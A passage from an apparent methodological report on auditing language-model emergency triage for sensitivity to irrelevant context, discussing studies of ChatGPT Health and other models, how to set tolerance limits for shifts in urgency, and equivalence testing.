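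But these outcomes can't show whether the label has any predictive value, because the researchers added it to a patient who may not have been a frequent visitor, and the outcome was the same with or without it. If real frequent visitors are less likely to deteriorate than other patients with the same findings, a model that used the label could be more accurate overall and still get these pairs wrong. Settling this would require outcomes for real frequent visitors, and even those would partly reflect how seriously staff had taken those patients.

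Stigmatizing phrases caused more harmful changes than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, UT Southwestern's example phrases differ in facts as well as tone, so tone alone can't explain the gap. One pair contrasts an "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with a patient who had "17 visits in the past 12 months". Another contrasts a patient on maintenance therapy for opioid use disorder with one who injected heroin that day. Recent heroin use is a poor reason to lower someone's priority, because it raises the risk of an overdose or a serious infection.

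Whether frequent visits matter depends on the reason for them. If a breathless patient has come in repeatedly with heart failure, those visits are evidence of danger. If a patient returns within days with the same complaint, the first treatment may have failed or the first doctor may have missed something. Seventeen visits for toothache are almost no help in assessing a new chest pain. A model that is given only the number of visits should ask about the reasons, or look them up, before treating that number as evidence for or against serious illness. It should be equally cautious about a psychiatric label when the new complaint is physical.

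### Opinions from friends and relatives

In January 2026, within days of the launch of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how other people's opinions affect its recommendations (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then made 16 versions of each of these 60 cases by varying the patient's race and sex, a barrier to care, and a statement from someone else, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious." Each of the 960 responses recommended one of the four levels that AcuityBench uses, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

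Three physicians set the correct levels, assigning a single level to 30 "clear" cases and accepting either of two neighboring levels in 30 borderline cases. The table combines two sets of results from the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The undertriage rates cover only clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or immediately. An answer to a borderline case counts as changed if it differs from the baseline answer.

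| Detail varied | Undertriage without it | Undertriage with it | Changed borderline answers without it | Changed borderline answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's opinion | 17.9% | 13.4% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Barrier to care | 17.0% | 14.3% | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| Patient is Black | 14.3% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Patient is a woman | 14.3% | 17.0% | 7.5% | 9.2% |

Only one of these differences was statistically significant: someone else's opinion changed borderline answers more often. The barriers, which were problems with insurance, transport or work, also added a sentence to the message but had little effect. The friend's opinion therefore probably mattered for what it said, not just because it made the message longer. However, the opinion came before the symptoms and the barrier came after them.

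The results for race and sex are inconclusive because the study could not rule out a meaningful difference in undertriage in either direction. The prompts mentioned race only for Black patients, so the study compared "Black" with no stated race. A model may assume that a patient is White when no race is stated.

The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues shows that other people's opinions can change borderline answers, but it is weak evidence that they mostly lower the urgency. The researchers summarize the result as an effect of friends and relatives who minimized symptoms, but their methods describe both false reassurance and false alarm, and the published rates combine the two. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 became less urgent and 19 more urgent. Eight of the 40 involved neither kind of statement.

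Of the 32 answers that changed when the message included an opinion, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. In 24 of the 30 borderline cases, however, that range ran from going to the emergency department immediately to seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A friend's remark could therefore delay a patient's care by up to two days, and the answer would still count as acceptable.

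In clear cases, opinions did not increase undertriage. In the published reply to reviewers, Ramaswamy suggests that opinions have little influence when clinical findings are strong, but can affect the answer in borderline cases because two answers are defensible. This fits the threshold rule, under which weak evidence can change the triage level only for patients near the threshold.

The threshold rule also helps explain when a friend's opinion should count. Suppose the woman with the ache has a 6% risk of a time-critical illness based on her findings, just above the 4.8% cutoff between levels 2 and 3. Her friend tells her it is nothing serious. If, among people with her findings, friends say this to 70% of those who have such an illness and 90% of those who don't, the remark multiplies her odds of illness by 70/90. This lowers her risk to about 4.7% and puts her in level 3.

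Those two percentages can differ only if friends notice something the findings leave out. If a friend has only heard the symptoms the patient typed into the chatbot, the friend's opinion adds no information, so the patient's risk stays at 6%. If the friend has seen her and thinks she looks well, the model should ask what the friend saw. It can then judge the observation directly, without guessing how reliable friends are in general.

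The following statements could all come from a relative:

| Statement | What it contributes | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| "My husband says it's nothing." | An opinion with no stated basis | Keep the level, and ask what he has noticed |
| "My husband says I was talking nonsense an hour ago." | A sign of new confusion | Raise the urgency |
| "My mother has dementia and is no more confused than usual." | Knowledge of her normal condition | Take it into account, but still check for other dangers |
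| "My sister is a nurse and says my pulse is irregular." | A physical finding from someone trained to check | Treat it as a finding, and check it if possible |
| "My wife thinks I should go to the hospital." | Alarm with no stated basis | Ask what worried her, without lowering the level |

A relative's observation can therefore justify less urgency as well as more. A daughter who sees her mother every day can correct the usual assumption at triage that confusion is new, but her assurance that her mother will be fine doesn't rule out an infection or a stroke.

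### The dispute over the ChatGPT Health test

The study attracted attention mainly because ChatGPT Health undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), recommending care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. It also overtriaged in 64.8% of responses to cases that patients could have managed at home. The emergency figure comes from only four cases of asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health did not undertriage in any of 128 responses.

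OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design of the ChatGPT Health study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." According to Medical Economics, OpenAI added that patients can answer follow-up questions in conversations with ChatGPT Health, and that the company was still improving the model before a wider release. The study prompted the model to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first.

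In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much this format mattered. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they gave the 60 published cases to six other models. On the four emergency cases, the models undertriaged in 16.7% of responses with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50.0%. When the models had to answer the same messages by choosing a letter, it was 20.8%.

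The 50% figure makes the free-form answers look more alarming than they were. They typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared, but the models that scored them classed this as care within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed a small sample also disagreed with the emergency label for the asthma case. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail in real emergencies.

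The dispute affects the finding about other people's opinions much less. The messages with and without an opinion used the same format, so format alone can't explain why the answers differed. The effect could be smaller in a longer conversation if the model asked what the friend had seen, or larger if the patient kept repeating the friend's view.

A more important weakness here is that ChatGPT Health answered each version only once. If the baseline answer was unusual, most of the other versions would count as changes. In the asthma case without objective findings, for example, Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for the baseline patient, and it did so for none of the other 15 versions. This was a clear case, so it was not counted among the changed borderline answers. An unusual baseline answer in a borderline case would affect messages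 with and without an opinion almost equally, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 3.3% and 13.3%.

Other models may be influenced even in clear emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models the asthma and ketoacidosis cases without objective findings, using all 16 versions of each. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions, and its answers varied most when the message included someone else's opinion.

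Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that irrelevant test results could affect whether the service showed a banner linking to a crisis line. In a scenario involving a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without test results but in none of the 16 with normal ones. Normal blood tests provide no information about the risk of suicide, so they should not have made a difference. In another scenario, the banner appeared more often with test results than without them (16 versions against 7), so the results did not affect the service in a consistent direction.

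### The chief complaint and the order of information

A patient's first words can also act as a label. A nurse usually starts by asking for the chief complaint, the main reason the patient gives for coming. Later answers may show that the problem is more dangerous than it sounded, so a good triage decision has to be open to revision.

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models revise their decisions well. The researchers used 425 nurse-patient conversations generated by language models and 50 written by clinicians. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, assigned an ESI level after the first four turns of each conversation and at four later points. Agreement with the correct levels was measured using a version of kappa that penalizes large errors more than small ones.

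The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete structured record, and lower when given the conversations. Giving them more of a conversation did not significantly improve their scores. The four open models gave the correct level a lower probability at the end of the conversation than after four turns, by a factor of roughly two to six on average. Yet the models could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked to, so they apparently had the relevant information but did not use it properly to set the level.

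Srirag and colleagues then removed parts of the conversations. Removing the opening turns, which contained the chief complaint, changed agreement after four turns by 0.02 to 0.21, and a difference remained throughout the conversation. Removing later turns had almost no effect.

The results only partly support the study's title, which suggests that models stick with whatever information comes first. When the researchers moved the chief complaint to the end, every model's score returned to its usual value once the complaint appeared, so the models relied heavily on the complaint wherever it came. Order still had some effect, because shuffling the turns changed the scores even when the models had read the whole conversation.

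Three clinicians did far better than the models on a sample of 50 of the generated conversations. The clinicians' agreement with the correct levels ranged from 0.887 to 0.943, while the best model reached 0.295. Both could choose when to answer, and the clinicians usually waited longer. Real triage is probably harder than this, given how often nurses assign the wrong ESI level. The generated conversations may contain unusually clear clues, which would make the clinicians' scores higher than they would be in real practice and the models' failure to use those clues more surprising.

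A different order of events can justify a different urgency level. Chest pain that began before a fall may have caused it, while chest pain that began afterward may come from a bruised rib. The order in which a nurse asks questions does not justify a different level. An auditor can therefore present the same facts in several orders, keeping the timing of every symptom explicit, and check that the level stays the same.

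The auditor should also put a positive control near the end of the conversation. If the woman with the ache mentions last year's heart attack only in her final answer, the model should respond to it as strongly as if she had mentioned it first. A model that fails this test may appear to be correctly ignoring a late remark about her housing or her husband's opinion when it has actually stopped using new information.

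## Choosing how large a shift to tolerate

If a model changes the urgency level it assigns to 4% of patients when their notes mention insurance, the auditor has to decide whether 4% is too many. The tolerance limit is the largest shift the auditor will accept for a given kind of context. The auditor should set it before the test, because loosening the limit is tempting once a promising model has narrowly exceeded it.

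No single limit suits every kind of context. Under a rule that no added fact may change more than 5% of answers, a model that responds properly to a patient's heart attack last year would fail, and a model that ignores it would pass.

### Upper limits, lower limits and case review

Facts with no bearing on urgency, such as insurance, need an upper limit on how much they shift the model's output. Medically relevant facts need a lower limit, which is the minimum share of cases in which the model must respond to them. Hospitals already use such minimums. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), a set of standards for US trauma centers, requires the trauma surgeon at a high-level center to reach the bedside within 15 minutes in at least 80% of the most serious alerts.

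A lower limit on the shift should apply only when clinicians agree that the fact changes the right level. A heart attack last year moves the 58-year-old woman with the ache from level 3 to level 2, but the same history should not change the level of a patient with a cut finger. Relevant facts also need a strict upper limit on shifts in the wrong direction. For example, a seizure should never make a child's case less urgent.

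Frequent visits or a psychiatric history matter in some cases and not in others, so no percentage cutoff can separate good responses from bad ones. Clinicians have to review each shift. A reviewer can read the version with the added fact, then choose the better of the model's two assigned levels without knowing which version each came from. If 100 of 1,000 pairs shift and two clinicians each spend three minutes on every shifted pair, the review takes ten hours in total. They should also read some pairs that did not shift, because a model can wrongly ignore repeated visits for heart failure in a patient who is breathless again. The auditor can then set a limit on the share of pairs in which reviewers reject the model's answer.

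### A fixed percentage or the model's own noise

The simplest upper limit is a round number, such as the 5% and 15% flip rates that *EQUITRIAGE* set in advance. A round number is easy to understand and allows a fair comparison of several models on the same cases.

But a round number isn't based on harm to patients. At a hospital with 100,000 visits a year, 5% could mean 5,000 patients, and the figure doesn't show whether they wait longer or are seen sooner. The flip rate also depends on how many borderline cases the auditor includes. Suppose a model changes its answer for 40% of borderline patients and for nobody else. If 10% of the test cases are borderline, the flip rate is 4%, which *EQUITRIAGE* would attribute to noise. If 40% are borderline, the flip rate is 16%, which *EQUITRIAGE* would call systematic bias.

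Choosing a sensible limit before seeing any results is also hard. After a pilot with two models, the researchers changed their test of whether a correction had worked, though they settled the new version before running the other three. They rightly disclosed the change. An auditor who needs a pilot should run it on separate cases, then set the limits before the main test.

Another option is to use the model's noise floor as the limit, so that a phrase may change answers no more often than repeating the same text does. This doesn't require more consistency than the model is capable of. However, it allows unreliable models larger shifts, so noise needs a separate upper limit. A model that changes 20% of its answers when the same text is repeated would be allowed a 20% shift, while one with a noise floor of 1% would fail at 2%. Noise can also mask a real effect, as the earlier calculation for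 the woman with the ache showed. The noise floor helps an auditor judge what the test can detect, but not how large a shift patients should have to accept.

### Disagreement among clinicians

Nurses often disagree, so it may seem unreasonable to demand more consistency from a model that would assist them. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 triage nurses from four Swiss hospitals assigned levels to the same 30 written cases. Their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement within single hospitals was little higher, ranging from 0.78 to 0.84. Most of the nurses (78%) felt confident or very confident about their answers.

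Agreement between nurses and doctors is similar. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* reports a weighted kappa of 0.70 between triage nurses and a physician. It also cites an early study at a Boston hospital, in which nurses and researchers chose the same level 77% of the time and levels that differed by one 22% of the time.

These averages hide large differences between cases. For AcuityBench, five emergency physicians independently judged each of 667 symptom descriptions. Linzmayer and colleagues then split the cases into 450 on which the physicians largely agreed (alpha 0.86) and 217 on which their agreement was close to chance (0.04). Some of that contrast comes from sorting the cases by agreement. Still, the physicians did not agree on an answer for a third of the cases, so a limit based on clinicians' disagreement would have to be much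 looser for some patients than for others.

Sax and colleagues found that the undertriage rate varied threefold across the 21 emergency departments in the Californian cohort. A limit based on local practice would therefore allow the largest shifts in the departments with the worst practice.

The main problem with this approach is that the Boston figure measures how often two people differ when they assess the same patient, while an audit measures how often one model's answer changes between two descriptions of the same patient. A closer human comparison gives each description to a different group of clinicians, as in the test where rewriting patients' messages changed physicians' accuracy by an average of only 0.8 percentage points.

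Random disagreement among nurses also does not justify a systematic shift against one group. Suppose 1,000 borderline patients live in shelters and 1,000 have homes, and all of them belong in level 2. Nurses disagree at random and put 100 patients from each group in level 3. A model also puts 200 patients in level 3, but 150 of them live in shelters and 50 have homes. The model makes the same number of errors as the nurses, but its errors are three times as likely to affect a patient from a shelter as a patient with a home. Random errors also tend to even out over a patient's repeated visits, and a second nurse may catch them, whereas a patient whose address causes the error faces it at every visit and in every hospital that uses the model.

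Suppose instead that the model puts 50 shelter patients and no housed patients in level 3. Both groups would be better off than with the nurses, which could be a good reason to use the model. That would not justify accepting the remaining shift, though, if the developer could remove it without losing the improvement.

An auditor also should not base the limit on nurses' own biases. Allowing a model the same gap between Black and White patients as in the Californian cohort would mean accepting an existing problem as the standard.

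### Zero tolerance for protected characteristics

Many people would say that the only acceptable limit for race is zero. A hospital that publishes a 2% limit appears to accept that some Black patients will wait longer because they are Black. The US rule on decision support tools prohibits discrimination and sets no permitted amount.

No test can show that the rate of shifts is exactly zero. Even if the answer shifts in none of 1,000 pairs, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. Most models also change some answers at random, so almost all of them, including those that treat every race alike, would fail a test that allowed no changes.

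Zero tolerance also can't apply to every protected characteristic in every case. Age is protected under the US rule, yet a newborn's age rightly makes a fever more urgent. Zero tolerance should apply to race, but to age, sex or disability only where clinicians agree that the characteristic doesn't affect urgency.

A workable version aims for no consistent shift in one direction. The auditor states in advance the smallest shift the test must be able to detect. If the test finds a consistent shift, the developer has to investigate it, even if the expected harm is tiny.

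### Calculating a limit from expected harm

Basing the limit on the harm that shifts would cause makes the reasons for it explicit, but requires figures that hospitals seldom have. The boundary between triage levels 2 and 3 is the natural place to start. In the Californian cohort, nurses put 61.4% of visits in level 3 and about 17.5% in level 2, and the largest group of undertriaged patients were those put in level 3 who belonged in level 2.

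Suppose a hospital wants a limit for the phrase "has no health insurance". All the figures in this example are invented.

- The hospital has 100,000 emergency visits a year, and 20% of them are near the boundary between levels 2 and 3.
- Of those 20,000 patients, 10% have no insurance, which leaves 2,000 visits.
- The phrase wrongly moves 5% of these patients, or 100 people, from level 2 to level 3.
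- One in ten of the people it moves has a time-critical illness, and the delay adds 2 percentage points to that person's risk of death or lasting damage. The average added risk for each person moved is therefore 10% × 2% = 0.2%.

The expected harm is 100 × 0.2% = 0.2 patients a year, or one seriously harmed patient every five years. Now suppose the hospital will accept no more than one every ten years, or 0.1 a year. Let H be this ceiling, n the number of borderline visits by patients with the fact, and r the average added risk for each patient moved. The highest acceptable rate of downward shifts is

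s = H / (n × r) = 0.1 / (2,000 × 0.002) = 2.5%.

This rate applies to borderline cases. If only a fifth of the auditor's test cases are borderline and no others shift, a 2.5% shift rate among borderline cases will be a 0.5% rate across the whole test.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable downward shift rate |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 2.5% |
| 10% of visits are near the boundary | 5% |
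| 40% of visits are near the boundary | 1.25% |
| Delay adds 0.5 points of risk for a seriously ill patient | 10% |
| Delay adds 5 points | 1% |
| The hospital accepts one harmed patient a year | 25% |
| The fact applies to half of all patients | 0.5% |
| The fact applies to 1% of patients | 25% |

The limit can vary even more when two of these figures are uncertain. It is 0.5% if 40% of visits are near the boundary and the added risk is 5 points, but 20% if those figures are 10% and 0.5 points. The calculation can't produce a precise limit from rough guesses, but it does show what someone proposing a 20% limit has to assume.

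The added risk from delay is the hardest figure to estimate, and it varies greatly between illnesses. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies. Compared with correctly triaged patients, undertriaged patients with a torn aorta waited 8.9 minutes longer for a CT order and 64 minutes longer for admission or transfer. Earlier research puts the death rate from tears near the heart at 0.5% to 2% for each hour after symptoms begin. If that rate applied throughout the extra 64 minutes, the delay would add roughly 0.5 to 2 percentage points to the risk of death.

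For patients with a major heart attack (one that shows a characteristic change on an electrocardiogram), undertriage made less than a minute's difference to when staff ordered the key tests. The hospitals had a protocol for triage nurses to arrange electrocardiograms, so these patients got one quickly whatever their triage level. The same downward shift can therefore be dangerous for one illness and nearly harmless for another, and a good protocol can make a hospital less vulnerable to a model's mistakes. The 64 minutes may also overstate the effect of the triage level, because patients with unusual symptoms are easier to undertriage and harder to diagnose. The statistical adjustment may not have fully removed that difference.

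The last two rows of the table show a flaw in using a yearly total as the ceiling. A fact that applies to 1% of patients gets a limit of 25%, so a model could wrongly move one in four of those patients and stay under the ceiling, because the group is too small to produce many deaths. The limit also depends on the number of patients the ceiling covers. If 50 such hospitals used the same model and shared one ceiling, the limit would fall from 2.5% to 0.05%, even though each patient's risk would be the same.

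Setting the ceiling per patient is fairer. In the original example, 0.1 harmed patients among 2,000 visits is one in 20,000. If the hospital applies that ceiling to every group, the limit is (1/20,000) / 0.002 = 2.5%, regardless of the group's size. The yearly total is still useful for deciding how urgently to fix a problem.

The calculation also leaves out pain, fear and the patients who give up and go home. And it treats a delay caused by a patient's insurance as no worse than one caused by chance. Anyone who thinks unequal treatment is wrong in itself should choose a stricter limit than the calculation gives.

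### Weighting direction and size

The harm calculation covers only shifts from level 2 to level 3. To include the others, an auditor can weight each type of shift and add up the weighted shifts. The table applies invented weights to two models, each of which changed 100 of 1,000 answers. Model A's shifts are the invented set used earlier to compare flip rates.

| Shift | Weight | Model A | Model B |
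|---|---|---|---|
| Down from level 2 to 3 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Down from level 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Down from level 3 to 4 | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| Up by one level | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Total shifts | | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted score | | 290 | 120 |

Both models have a flip rate of 10%, with 60 downward shifts and 40 upward ones. Model A's score is more than twice as high because most of its downward shifts take patients out of level 2. A drop from level 2 to level 4 has twice the weight of a drop to level 3, because staff may place the patient behind nearly everyone else and are less likely to recheck someone who seems to have a minor problem. Upward shifts add to the score instead of cancelling downward ones, since one patient's shorter wait doesn't make up for another's longer one.

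The weights are value judgments, and a single score can hide a few very dangerous shifts among many harmless ones. Two-level jumps therefore need a separate limit. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) provides a precedent. It tested six models on patient messages and measured severe undertriage separately from undertriage in general.

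### Unequal limits in trauma triage

Trauma care has used different limits for the two directions for many years. Paramedics have to decide whether to take an injured patient to a trauma center or an ordinary hospital. In this setting, undertriage means taking a seriously injured patient to an ordinary hospital, and overtriage means taking someone with lesser injuries to a trauma center unnecessarily. The 5% and 35% targets mentioned earlier apply to this decision, according to *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022).

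The targets are unequal because missing a serious injury can be fatal. Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults had 20% lower hospital mortality at the highest-level trauma centers than at ordinary hospitals. Reducing one error also tends to increase the other, so a system that misses very few serious injuries will produce many false alarms.

*Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria* reports that the American College of Surgeons recommended rates of 30% to 50% for overtriage and less than 5% to 10% for undertriage in 2006, then lowered the overtriage range to 25% to 35% in 2014. The college's 2022 standards, last revised in July 2025, require trauma centers to review both rates, but that requirement includes no target. The college released a new edition in October 2026 that takes effect in October 2027.

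Actual performance is often far from the targets. A systematic review cited by Newgard and colleagues found undertriage of 14% to 34% and overtriage of 12% to 31%. About half of seriously injured older adults in the United States are treated outside trauma centers. The 5% figure therefore works as a goal for improvement, and a hospital that used it to approve or reject systems would reject nearly all of them. An auditor should say whether a limit is a goal or a condition for approval. Each group also needs its own result, as the figures for older adults show, because an average can look acceptable while one group does much worse.

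A percentage is also hard to interpret without its denominator. In *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation*, a Swedish study of when hospitals should call a full trauma team, staff failed to call one for 50 severely injured patients. They were 4.8% of the 1,037 patients for whom staff did not call the full team, which would meet the target, but 53.8% of the 93 patients with severe injuries. Model A's 40 drops out of level 2 are likewise only 4% of all 1,000 pairs, but if only 200 of the plain cases were in level 1 or 2, they are 20% of those cases.

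The choice of reference standard can matter nearly as much. In *Evaluation of a trauma team activation protocol revision*, undertriage at a Norwegian hospital was 28% when researchers judged need by injury severity and 15% when they judged it by whether the patient had an emergency procedure.

### The cost of upward shifts to other patients

Looser limits on upward shifts disadvantage other patients, as in the earlier example of a queue, which is a valid objection to them. The precedent from trauma care supports this objection, since the Norwegian researchers argue that the only reason to accept overtriage is that some may be necessary to avoid undertriage. An upward shift caused by a patient's insurance has no such justification, because it doesn't help the model find more seriously ill patients.

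A looser limit on upward shifts is still reasonable because an unnecessary upward shift usually does less harm than a downward one. But loosening the limit in proportion to the difference in harm would allow far too many upward shifts. If undertriage is 20 times as harmful as overtriage, for example, a 2.5% limit on downward shifts would mean a 50% limit on upward ones. In a hospital with 100,000 visits and the Californian mix of levels, about 17,500 patients are in level 2. If half of the 20,000 borderline patients joined them, level 2 would grow by 57%, and its sickest patients would wait behind many who could have waited safely. If 5% joined them, it would grow by about 6%.

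The 20-to-1 ratio describes the harm from one mistake when the rest of the queue stays the same. It doesn't hold when thousands of patients move together, so the limit on upward shifts should also depend on how many extra level 2 patients the department can treat promptly. This limit matters most when resources are scarcest. *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation*, a German study, warns that overtriage during a mass casualty event uses up limited resources and could reduce overall survival.

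Some studies give the numbers needed to see what a choice of limits implies about the relative harm of misses and false alarms. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria* reports the effect of no longer calling a Swiss hospital's trauma team for car and truck occupants solely because of the type of crash. The hospital would have had 257 fewer overtriaged patients (false alarms) and 8 more undertriaged ones (misses), or about 32 false alarms avoided for each additional miss. Someone should therefore favor the change only if they think a miss is less than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm.

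The harm from a miss also depends on what happens to the patient afterward. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites a study in which 30% of undertriaged patients (those who met the criteria for a full trauma team but didn't get one) died, compared with 21% of correctly triaged patients. In the German hospital the paper examined, none of the few undertriaged patients died. A ratio taken from one hospital may therefore be wrong for another.

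Some upward shifts correct an answer that was too low, so an auditor should have clinicians check a sample of these shifts before counting them all as overtriage.

### Who should set the limit

Neither the developer nor a hospital that has paid for the model should set the limit alone, because the developer wants the model to pass and the hospital may too. Clinicians can estimate how many patients are near a boundary and how a delay would affect them. But medical training does not qualify someone to decide how many harmed patients are acceptable, or whether a delay caused by poverty is worse than one caused by chance.

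The US trauma guideline shows how a profession can make such decisions carefully. The panel that revised it included paramedics, nurses, surgeons, emergency physicians, researchers and administrators. It met twice and considered survey responses from 3,958 emergency medical workers. A steering committee then kept sending drafts to outside organizations until it had dealt with every comment. However, the published list of participants includes no patients. The definitions of mistriage in the Californian research likewise came from five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses.

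Patients should take part because they bear the consequences of shifts in either direction. The group should include people whom downward shifts would affect, such as those who have been homeless or have a psychiatric diagnosis, and people who might wait longer because of upward shifts. Patients may also raise harms that clinicians overlook, such as feeling humiliated after being passed over repeatedly or avoiding the hospital next time.

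A few patients can't represent everyone, and those with the least stable lives are the hardest to recruit. Paying them and meeting where they already receive help would reduce the problem but not remove it. Patients may also find it hard to choose a shift rate directly. It would be easier to show them the harm calculation in whole numbers, such as one seriously harmed patient every ten years, and ask for the most harm they would accept.

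Clinicians can then estimate the risks, patients and clinicians can together choose the ceiling and the relative weight of the two errors, and the auditor can turn their choices into limits. The hospital's leadership should approve the limits and publish them with the reasons before the test. If the group can't agree on a ceiling, the auditor can report whether the model passes under each proposed ceiling. If it passes under all of them, the group doesn't need to settle its disagreement.

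### A sample set of limits

The limits below are an illustration, not a standard. They combine several of the sources because each suits a different kind of context. Every row except the first uses a neutral sentence of similar length as the comparison, and percentages refer to borderline cases unless otherwise noted. The "net" downward shift is the share of pairs that cross from level 2 to level 3 minus the share that cross the other way, which removes most of the effect of noise.

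| Context | Illustrative limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text submitted twice | At most 5% of pairs differ | A judgment about how reliable the model should be for everyone |
| Race, and sex where it has no bearing | An aim of zero, and a net shift of less than 1% in either direction | Zero tolerance, with an allowance for what a test can detect |
| Insurance, housing, doubtful wording, or a relative's unexplained opinion | Net downward shift of at most 2.5%, and net upward shift of at most 5% | Expected harm, and the number of extra level 2 patients the department can treat |
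| Crowding | Net shift of at most 1% in either direction | Expected harm, with a stricter limit because crowding affects everyone present |
| Last year's heart attack, where clinicians agree that it changes the level from 3 to 2 | At least 90% of cases move to level 2, and at most 1% move down | Clinicians' judgment |
| Fever during chemotherapy | At least 99% of all cases, borderline or not, are in level 1 or 2 | An explicit ESI rule |
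| Frequent visits or psychiatric history | Reviewers reject a downward shift in at most 2.5% of pairs | Clinical review of each shift, combined with expected harm |
| Any fact with no bearing on urgency | Downward jumps of two or more levels in at most 1 of every 1,000 pairs of any kind, with a review of each | Severity of the possible harm |

Opposite changes can cancel out in the net shift, so the auditor should also compare the total flip rate for each phrase with the rate for the neutral sentence. If the difference is large, the auditor should review individual cases even if the net shift is within the limit.

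A hospital would need to replace these figures with its own. A downward shift is more dangerous in a hospital where patients with chest pain wait an hour for an electrocardiogram than it was in the Californian hospitals. If the delay added 5 percentage points of risk for a seriously ill patient instead of 2, the 2.5% limits would fall to 1%.

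## Testing whether a model stays within the limit

A limit of 2.5% applies to the model's true shift rate, which an auditor could know exactly only by testing an unlimited number of similar cases. A real test uses a sample, so the observed rate can fall on the wrong side of the limit by chance. The auditor needs a rule for deciding when the sample is good enough evidence that the true rate is within the limit.

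### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the context makes no difference, and rejects it only if the results would be surprising under that assumption. Small tests seldom produce such results, so a model can look safe because the auditor tested too few cases. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) makes the same point about treatments, where a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers made this mistake, claiming equivalence after an ordinary test found no significant difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

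A nonsignificant result can leave a substantial difference possible. In the ChatGPT Health test, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference in undertriage between Black patients (17.0%) and White patients (14.3%), but the data were compatible with anything from about 8 percentage points less undertriage for Black patients to 14 points more. That interval is too wide to support their description of the service as "showing resistance to sociodemographic biases", though they also say that the interval rules out definitive conclusions.

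The percentages represent 19 of 112 responses and 16 of 112, a difference of three. That difference comes entirely from one case of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which ChatGPT Health undertriaged four of the eight Black versions and one of the eight White versions. The comparison used only 14 cases. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so narrowing this one from about 11 points on either side to 2.5 would take roughly 19 times as many cases, or about 270.

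### Reversing the burden of proof

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the shift is at least as large as the limit. The model passes only if the data rule this out. The standard version is the two one-sided tests procedure, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for psychologists. One test rules out a shift above the upper limit, and the other a shift below the lower limit. A non-inferiority test checks only one direction, so it suits a limit that applies only to downward shifts.

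*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the auditor's starting assumption decides who bears the burden of proof. An auditor who presumes that a model complies has to find enough evidence that it doesn't, whereas if the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the provider has to supply evidence that it does. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that regulatory audits of companies should presume noncompliance.

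The reversed burden can delay a good model that might have helped patients, just because nobody paid for a large enough test. But before a hospital starts using a model, the developer can usually pay for more test cases, while patients can't protect themselves from a shift that nobody has measured. The reversed burden is therefore reasonable for approving a model, but less clearly right for withdrawing one that has already improved care.

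In an example from outside medicine, *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) tested whether Resemble AI's detector of AI-generated speech was equally accurate for different groups of speakers. The researchers, most of whom work for the company, set a limit of 2 percentage points on the difference in accuracy. The detector was 98.7% accurate for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% accurate for those from the west. The 99% interval for the difference ran from 0.3 to 1.7 points, so the detector passed even though the difference was statistically significant.

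They also randomly split four sets of 2,560 similar recordings in half. Two of the four splits failed the test, although the halves differed only by chance. A sample can therefore be too small to demonstrate equivalence even when there is no real difference. The regional result also shows that passing depends on what the limit measures. The detector's error rate was 2.3% for western speakers and 1.3% for eastern ones, so accuracy differed by only one percentage point, but the western error rate was over one and a half times the eastern rate.

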